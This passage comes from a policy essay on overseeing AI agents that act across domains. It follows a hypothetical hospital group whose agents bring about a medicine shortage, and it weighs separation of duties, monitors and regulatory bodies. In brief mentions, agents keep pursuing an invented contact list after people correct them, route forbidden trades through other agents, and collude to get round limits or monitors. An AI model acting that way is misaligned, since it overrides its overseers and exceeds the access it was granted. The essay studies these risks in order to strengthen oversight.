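A deployer can also use a separate agent in each domain, with no shared memory between them. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes how to divide the work. Designers list everything each process has to read or write, group the processes into roles, and let each agent see only the information for its role.

Reid and colleagues describe how a mistake spread among agents that shared memory. In the AI Village, a public experiment in 2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file for the list in a shared folder, and later agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people kept telling them it wasn't real. The agents also shared a group chat, so separate folders alone might not have stopped the mistake from spreading.

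A less strict arrangement lets an agent cross domains if a person approves the step. DRCF wants clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for approval. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, but adjusting permissions to the risk in fields such as health care. It also suggests rules on which permissions an agent may pass to another. Without such rules, a purchasing agent that isn't allowed to trade could ask a trading agent to trade for it. Reid and colleagues warn that AI agents are especially likely to treat such a request as authorised.

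The narrowest option is a strict check at a chokepoint, such as a very large purchase of one medicine, with few limits elsewhere.

### Accountants, banks and Drexler

Accountants have long used separation of duties, under which the person who approves an invoice can't also pay it, so a thief needs an accomplice. *L3M* (2026) describes a system that runs AI agents under similar rules. For example, an agent that prepares a letter can't send it, and an agent can grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself.

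Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson lost £827 million in Singapore. He also ran the office that settled his trades, which helped him hide the losses. Société Générale separated trading from settlement, but in 2008 it lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions built up by its trader Jérôme Kerviel. He had previously worked in a department that processed trades, and he used fake transactions to hide his positions. The bank's inquiry found that his trading had set off more than 70 alerts. Staff had mostly followed their procedures but had accepted his explanations.

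Banks also use information barriers. Staff who advise on a takeover know secrets that the bank's traders could profit from, so the bank keeps the two groups' files and conversations apart. Anyone who needs to cross the barrier must get approval from the compliance department. A small compliance team can see both sides and watches the bank's trading in the companies concerned.

These barriers can fail when people on one side have influence over the other. In 2003, ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle American regulators' charges that investment bankers had influenced the firms' supposedly independent research. The settlement barred the firms from linking analysts' pay to investment-banking revenue. Scandals like this can't show how often barriers fail, because they leave out the barriers that work.

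Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied a similar idea to AI systems far more capable than people. His "Comprehensive AI Services" would provide general intelligence through many bounded services, without needing a single agent that pursues broad goals. One of these services would develop new ones. In cancer research, for example, different systems could model biology, run experiments and compare proposals, while people oversaw funding and clinical use.

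Drexler thinks collusion among such systems would be fragile if there were many of them with different knowledge and roles, and if any one critic could expose the others. He also proposes that they keep no memory from one problem to the next. Three agents built on the same model would lack much of this diversity. Reid and colleagues cite research on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

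A single language model can now write code, translate and answer medical questions, whereas Drexler expected broad abilities to come mainly from combining specialised systems. This weakens his forecast more than his proposal, because he also argued that a system with wide knowledge can safely do a narrow job, such as translation. A deployer can also assign one general model to several narrow jobs. But Drexler warned that connected services might together behave like an agent that nobody had designed.

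### How well do limits on AI agents work?

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested ways to limit an AI agent's permissions, using written tasks for an invented company with six departments. An agent could hold up to 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, and Noyan gave riskier permissions more weight. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted access. When a small language model also read each task and chose the permissions for it, the two limits together removed 84.4%.

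Limits on a whole domain may therefore leave an agent with far more access than it needs, but the tighter limits disrupted honest work. They removed at least one permission the agent needed in 21% of the test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a practical system should do this in fewer than 10%.

Noyan also tested the most direct way to stop a cross-domain plan, which is to ban risky combinations of permissions. The bans added no measurable benefit when the task check was working. Without it, they removed 11.5–13.6% of the weighted access in three departments and blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan thinks the bans would work better with more detailed permissions and with checks while the agent is working.

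These figures measure access, not prevented harm. The hospital group's agent needed every permission it used for its job.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a system that separates the planning, approval, execution and auditing of an agent's actions and confines the agent to a restricted environment. Jing reports that, in a benchmark, these measures cut successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7% but wrongly blocked 11.1% of harmless tasks. The benchmark did not cover collusion between agents, and Jing cites a warning that separation of duties can fail if agents can approve one another's requests.

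Most deployers may not be using detailed limits yet. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that fine-grained permission control was uncommon, but predicted that it would become more common as the technology matures.

### The hospital group with three agents

Suppose the hospital group replaces its single agent with three. One maintains the protocols, one handles supply contracts and hedges, and one ranks research proposals. They share no memory and can't message one another. Whether this prevents the shortage depends on what caused it.

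| What was behind the plan | Effect of using three agents |
|---|---|
| An agent that pursues trading profits | It can still trade, but it can't raise demand for the medicine or end research into substitutes |
| A finance director who can instruct only the contracts agent | He has to persuade clinical and research staff to help |
| A finance director who can instruct all three agents | Very little, because he can give each agent its part |
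| An ordinary instruction to cut costs | Very little, because each agent can arrive at its part independently |

The unintended shortage could happen almost exactly as before. The protocol agent favours the medicine because it works well and costs less. Orders rise, so the contracts agent secures the supply and hedges the price. The research agent reads the hospital group's published protocols, finds that doctors already have a good treatment, and ranks the substitutes low.

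The agents influenced one another through orders and documents that any hospital needs, without passing secret messages. People can create the same links, for instance when the chief pharmacist tells the purchasing office to expect more demand. Rising prices can spread the problem to other hospitals, whose agents may respond by buying early and so worsen the shortage.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find some of these links before deployment. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. It keeps the arrow only if their permissions are far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between two permissions is:

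distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the level of the smallest unit that contains both permissions, counting the whole organisation as level 0 and a department as level 1. F measures sensitivity, from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. The smallest unit that contains both a clinical permission and a financial one is the whole hospital group, so D is 0 and the distance is at least 0.5. For two different resources within the finance department, D is at least 1 and the distance is at most 0.25.

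If the hospital group sets its threshold at 0.5, the method keeps an arrow from the protocol agent to the contracts agent, because the protocol agent creates orders that the contracts agent reads and their permissions span two departments. The arrow could prompt someone to ask what happens when a protocol change raises demand, but it shows only that influence is possible. Parisel offers a theory and a worked example but no field test. The method also covers only resources inside an organisation, so it would miss links that run through a market price.

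### What would be lost?

Much of the value of general-purpose AI comes from working across domains. If the contracts agent knew about a protocol change months ahead, it could check whether suppliers had enough of the medicine and warn the clinical committee. Separating the agents could therefore cause a shortage that a single agent would have prevented.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* acknowledges a related advantage of using one agent for every role. A single agent avoids what database engineers call write skew, in which two changes each satisfy a rule when checked on their own but break it together. For example, the protocol agent might drop an older medicine because research into a substitute is under way, while the research agent ends that research because the older medicine is still in use. Both reasons were true when the agents checked, but the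 hospital group is left with neither the medicine nor the research.

Separation also makes agents less adaptable. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that systems with separated privileges are hard to keep flexible while they run, and that no existing solution is perfect.

Competition may push deployers to remove limits. A hospital group whose agent can coordinate everything might respond faster and need fewer staff than its rivals. Drexler replies that speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as high-frequency trading, and that in strategic decisions people can ask AI for good options and still choose for themselves. This is reasonable for a merger, but the hospital group's plan consisted of many small decisions that a manager might never recognise as strategic. Drexler also admits that people may build agents with open-ended goals such as making money, which he considers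 a particularly hard problem. Someone who wants such an agent has a reason to let it work in every domain.

Human approval could become a formality. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and 1% of them cross domains, one person would need more than eight hours to review the 50 approval requests at ten minutes each. If 10% cross domains, the deployer would need about ten people for that agent alone. Reviewers would probably also become less careful as requests piled up, which is what happened with Anthropic's paid testers.

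The deployer could instead require approval when an agent gains access to a new domain, and let routine actions proceed. A purchasing agent gets its first trading account only once, so managers can spend an hour on that decision. For the remaining requests, Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload, slowing the agents if requests exceed that limit, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers notice them.

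Separating duties can also hide the whole plan from the overseer. Reid and colleagues point out that when several agents share a task, no single log contains all the reasoning behind the result. Unless someone has a combined view, the separation would recreate sector-by-sector oversight inside the hospital group. The "wall" between intelligence officers and criminal investigators before September 2001 had a similar effect.

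### Combining limits with monitoring

The banks' compliance teams suggest a way to have both. The hospital group could keep its three agents apart but let a monitor read all their logs. The monitor would have no power to edit protocols or place trades, so a faulty or hacked monitor couldn't directly carry out a plan. Pooling the records would still create privacy and security problems, though the monitor might need only the medicine's name, quantities and prices.

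Limits would make monitoring easier. If the contracts agent may use clinical information only through an approved demand forecast, the monitor can check every use of that forecast instead of sampling all the agent's work. An attempt to open patient records or edit a protocol would be a clear violation, which the monitor could flag without inferring a larger plan.

The monitor would cover cases that limits can't prevent. It could compare the quantity in the supply contracts with the national supply, and check whether the research agent had ranked every substitute low. These checks could reveal the unintended shortage even though all three agents had stayed within their permissions. Reid and colleagues advise using different models to do the work and to check it. That would be useful here, because a monitor built on the same model as the agents might overlook the same problem.

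The hospital group could start by banning any agent that can change demand for a medicine from also taking positions on its price. Most of the group's work doesn't need both powers, so this should interfere much less than a ban on all cross-domain work. The contracts agent could still hedge, but someone would have to check that its hedges weren't speculative.

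## Who should be responsible for the whole picture?

The hospital group's board could put one manager in charge of everything its AI agents do, with access to every department's logs. That manager could check whether the hedges were speculative and whether anyone was still working on a substitute for the medicine. But the shortage also depends on the drug's makers, the broker and other hospitals, and the manager would have no authority over them. So someone responsible for the whole picture would have to work above the level of a single deployer.

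Governments and companies have tried or proposed five arrangements. The table shows how each would probably fare with the hospital group.

| Arrangement | What it would see | What it could order | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum of regulators | What each member knows and may lawfully share | Nothing as a forum, though members keep their own powers | No member suspects anything, so nobody raises the case |
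| Single AI regulator | The agent's tools and purpose | Changes to the agent, or its withdrawal | Officials approve the agent without understanding medicine or finance |
| Central office above sector authorities | The developer's documents and whatever the sector authorities pass on | Changes to the AI, but rarely to the hospital group's purchases | The sector authorities don't pass on the relevant facts |
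| Evaluators inside the developer | Text that passes through the developer's models | Nothing, though they can warn managers or the public | The developer limits what they may examine or publish |
| Shared incident reports | Harm and near misses that somebody recognises | Nothing | The reports arrive after the pharmacies are empty |

### A forum of regulators

The DRCF, the British regulators' forum, is a well-developed example. Its March 2026 paper describes how small changes in a retail assistant's work could put it under different regulators. If the assistant recommends store credit or insurance, the FCA's rules may apply. If it collects prices from other shops' websites, it may legally count as a search engine, which Ofcom regulates. Regulators who meet regularly can at least agree on who should ask which question.

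DRCF expects harm to arise at network level even when every agent looks benign. This is harder for a forum to deal with because no member has an obvious reason to raise it. DRCF suggests mapping how agents connect and adopting new monitoring tools, but says its paper is not a guide to any member's policy. One member, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), already uses an AI agent to look for drip pricing, in which a seller reveals compulsory fees late in a purchase. That agent can follow a purchase as a shopper would, but the hospital group's contracts are private.

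The DRCF itself can't compel anyone to hand over data. It calls itself "a voluntary forum for collaboration". According to its *Call for Views* (2025), it is "not a standalone legal entity", so a company that answers one of its consultations is in effect writing to each of the four regulators. The members can demand information under their own laws, but those laws generally prohibit them from sharing a firm's confidential information unless the firm consents or a legal exception applies. Some exceptions let one regulator help another, so the members can share information about a particular case, but a permanent pool of all their files would be much harder to justify.

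In October 2026 the four regulators issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which shop, book and deal with businesses for their users. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the statement as covering current work, future cooperation and how existing law applies. *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, summarises the statement's questions for businesses, such as how an agent gets permission to act and who is responsible if something goes wrong. The regulators also wrote to ministers on 16 November (DRCF, 2026). The regulators expect firms to contact them early, meet legal requirements before launch, and check later changes to the product against those requirements. Neither the statement nor the letter could give the DRCF new powers, which would take legislation.

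Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK eight days after the letter. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes how three members of the forum responded. The CMA had persuaded Meta to change its consumer terms. The ICO, the data-protection authority, obtained a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement. The FCA stressed that whether an agent needs authorisation depends on what it actually does. LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* reports that the CMA and the ICO had been talking to Meta before the launch.

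The regulators acted early and won some changes, but each dealt with its own part of the product. Their approach also relied on a cooperative company and a well-known product. The hospital group's agent is internal, so newspapers would not report its launch. The medicines regulator isn't a member of the forum either, so the official most likely to hear about a shortage would not be at its meetings. The forum might help if the FCA was already suspicious of the hedge and needed to know whom to ask about the protocols.

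One remedy is to give the forum a legal basis. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* recommends this as an option, along with a national AI centre that would lead the forum and look for gaps between regulators.

### A single AI regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) goes further and calls for the British Parliament to create a single body to co-ordinate AI regulation. The committee, which has members from both houses, heard evidence for more than a year. It concluded in September that many regulators tackle some AI harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI".

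In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights says the new regulator would receive people's concerns about AI, monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing. High-risk systems would also need approval in advance, whereas existing regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block them. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, adds that the regulator could take systems off the market.

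Prior approval could help in the hospital group's case. The group's application would have to explain what the agent was for and which tools it used, so an official would see a protocol editor and a trading account on the same form. The regulator could approve the agent on condition that it never used both for the same medicine.

But the group might never have to apply. The committee would require approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and software that updates guidance and buys supplies might not seem to pose such a risk. The group could also get approval for a purchasing agent and then add the trading account in March. The regulator would need to require a new application for some changes, much as DRCF's members expect firms to reassess a product that has changed. A finance director who used a separate agent for each part of the plan could submit three ordinary applications.

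Opinion in Parliament is divided. Parallel Parliament (2026) records a June debate in which Lord Harper, a member of the previous government, opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and weigh those principles against their duties on growth and innovation. Holmes, also a member of the House of Lords, argues against this kind of view in *the urgent need for uk ai legislation now*, saying that multiple regulators without AI expertise "in reality look like no competent regulator at all". Holmes wants an AI authority to coordinate the existing regulators.

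The regulators told the committee in February that they would prefer a coordinating body to a super-regulator, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. But they have an interest in keeping their own roles. They also asked for more money. A new regulator would need more money too, to hire people who understand medicine, finance and the other fields in which AI agents work.

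Britain has already tried a single regulator in one sector. From 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised nearly all financial firms, a job that several bodies had previously shared. After the bank Northern Rock failed in 2007, the FSA's own auditors found its supervision of the bank unacceptable. Despite its broad remit, the FSA had paid too little attention to a bank that relied heavily on short-term borrowing. The government abolished the FSA in 2013 and split its work between two regulators. The FSA's failure doesn't prove that separate regulators would have done better, and in countries that had several, the regulators missed similar dangers.

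The British proposal may never become law. Rijo notes that the government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models in July 2024 and had not introduced a bill more than two years later.

### A central office above the sector authorities

The EU's AI Office is a version of this. Since August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models. It can also order developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

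In 2026, the Digital Omnibus extended the office's role to many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and to AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee some areas, including AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI in financial institutions. These exceptions preserve sector expertise, but they leave medicine and finance partly outside the remit of the one office that might connect them.

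If the hospital group bought a finished agent from the company that built the agent's model, the AI Office could ask that company how the agent's tools worked together. If the group assembled its own agent from a purchased model, a national authority would normally be responsible for the agent. In either case, the AI Office couldn't order the group to release its stock of medicine or close its positions, because the office enforces only the AI Act.

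In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, proposed a lighter design in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024. Sector agencies would keep their own rules, and the federal government would build the capacity to deal with risks that cross sectors, including national registries of high-risk AI deployments, harmful incidents and audits. Like the agent card that Chan and colleagues suggested, a registry entry for the hospital agent could show that it both traded and edited protocols. But the NTIA could only recommend these measures, and a new administration with different priorities took office ten months later.

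### How well has a council of regulators worked in finance?

The closest precedent for a central office with several agencies under it is the American Financial Stability Oversight Council. Congress created it in 2010 because no agency had been responsible for dealing with dangers to the whole financial system before the 2008 crisis. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the main financial regulators. Unlike DRCF, it has a research office in the Treasury that can demand data from financial companies, by subpoena if necessary, and it can place a large company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision.

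The council used the second power on the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and on the lender GE Capital. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned the decision, partly because the council hadn't weighed the costs. The council released the other three companies between 2016 and 2018, which left no companies on the list. GE Capital had sold much of its business by the time it was released, so the threat of stricter supervision may have had the effect the council wanted.

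Archegos counts more heavily against the council. The council was meant to notice risks that fell between regulators, and it had existed for over ten years when Archegos defaulted. Its working group on hedge funds had lapsed, and the Treasury Secretary revived it a few days after the default. The council also depended on its members for information, and none of them could see the firm's swaps.

The council has had more success when it pressed a member to act. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dropped plans for stricter rules on money-market funds because most of its commissioners opposed them. The council then proposed a formal recommendation, which would have obliged the SEC to adopt the rules or explain in writing why not. The SEC adopted different reforms in 2014. It might have done so anyway, but the duty to comply or explain is a useful idea for AI oversight because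 it makes an agency respond without transferring its powers.

A similar council for AI agents could include medicines, financial and data-protection authorities, and have its own staff to request records. It could ask the medicines authority to look at the hospital group's contracts and require a written answer. But it would still need a reason to look at that hospital group, and its members would have less knowledge in common than those of the American council, who all work on finance.

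### Outside evaluators inside the company

Unlike any public authority, developers see activity in every domain where customers use their hosted models. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay with a three-part plan to slow AI development. Nation.Cymru's *Committee warns new AI Bill is needed to address human rights threats* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported it. Part of the plan was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

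Outsiders can find problems that a company misses, such as the weaknesses that testers found in OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents. But access on the company's terms has limits. The Hugging Face investigation, for example, was brief and did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. An evaluator based at the company all year would have more time, but would still need a written right to choose what to examine and to publish the results.

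Banks have had government examiners on their premises for decades, with mixed results. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office. A Senate subcommittee found that the main American bank regulator had about 65 examiners on site at the bank. The bank omitted important information about the trades from some of its reports, but others showed that the traders were repeatedly exceeding their risk limits, and the examiners didn't follow up. The examiners also had legal powers that evaluators invited in by an AI company would lack.

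The hospital group would be a hard case for evaluators at its AI developer. Their main job would presumably be to check how the developer builds and controls its models, so they might not look at customers' work. If they did, they could see the protocols, contracts and trades that passed through the model, unless the group had bought a service that doesn't store logs. But they couldn't see how much of the medicine other hospitals needed. The developer might also hesitate to confront a large customer, as Credit Suisse hesitated to confront Archegos.

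They would be much better placed to notice the twenty medium-sized groups whose agents all favoured one drug, provided all twenty used the same developer.

### Shared incident reports

Aviation offers the strongest case for sharing reports of failures. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the crew that crashed worked for TWA. The United States then set up a national system for crews to report such near misses. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

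Sharing could help with AI agents too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the twenty hospital groups has a 20% chance of noticing and reporting that its agent is buying an unusual amount of the drug. If the chances are independent, a shared system would have a 93% chance of receiving at least two reports. A supervisor of only one group would get at most one report and would probably treat it as a local problem.

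The system would also have to accept reports that don't fit the usual form. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the EU's draft guidance for assuming one system and one event. Under that guidance, someone would struggle to describe three agents that caused a shortage over a year, and might give up or report only the last contract. A better form would let people name several systems, give a period instead of a date, and refer to other reports. Somebody would also have to read the reports together.

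Fernández Ashman and colleagues also point out that the draft gave users, researchers and whistleblowers no clear way to report. This matters for the hospital group because its managers believe they are saving money, so they have nothing to report. The only person with a complaint might be a pharmacist at another hospital who couldn't get the medicine, or a researcher whose project on a substitute had lost its funding.

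Even with such changes, a reporting system deals mostly with harm that people have recognised. A pilot usually knows about a near miss, but a hospital buyer who signs a sensible contract doesn't know that the contract is part of a larger plan. Reports are therefore more likely to prevent a second shortage than the first.

### Why not put one body in charge of everything?

Giving several overseers some authority over the same activity can be useful, even if it looks wasteful. If one agency gets too close to an industry or ignores a problem, another can still act. The 2003 settlement over biased share research began with a state-law investigation of Merrill Lynch by New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, who published embarrassing emails from the firm's analysts in 2002. The national regulators, who had already been responsible for the same firms, then joined in with a wider investigation.

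Competition between agencies can also weaken oversight when companies choose who supervises them. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status, which moved it to the Office of Thrift Supervision. That office depended on fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly failed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office. Overlapping authority for AI is therefore safer if each overseer can act without the company having chosen it or given consent.

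Having several overseers also avoids a single point of failure, but only if each can see enough. Suppose three overseers with access to the whole record each have a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous plan. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one recognises it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If each sees only one domain, they may all miss it, however many there are. The gain would be smaller if all three relied on the same AI model to read the logs.

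Having several overseers adds safety, but it also has drawbacks. If each overseer could halt an agent's work and wrongly did so in 1% of cases, three independent overseers would wrongly halt about 3%. Keeping three complete copies of the record would also give thieves three targets, and more officials would have the chance to misuse it. One compromise is to let several overseers inspect the same sealed logs under the same rules, without keeping their own copies.

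### Dividing the job

None of the five arrangements would reliably detect the hospital group's plan, but they fail for different reasons, so a combination could work better than any one alone. The easiest part to introduce would be requiring large deployers to name one person responsible for everything their agents do across domains. That person would also be the obvious one for outsiders to question.

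A small public office could then handle patterns that involve several organisations. It would receive incident reports and run agreed queries on records that stay with the organisations, using the earlier design for searching without a central store. It would need a legal right to answers, which the DRCF doesn't have. It wouldn't need the power to suspend treatment or freeze an account, because sector regulators have the expertise for those decisions.

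The office should send the whole case to both the financial supervisor and the medicines regulator and name one of them to lead. Otherwise each might close its own half of the case, as separate reviewers do at the Dutch banks. The lead regulator would have until a fixed date to act or explain in writing why it had not. For the hospital group, that date would have to fall before the medicine ran out.
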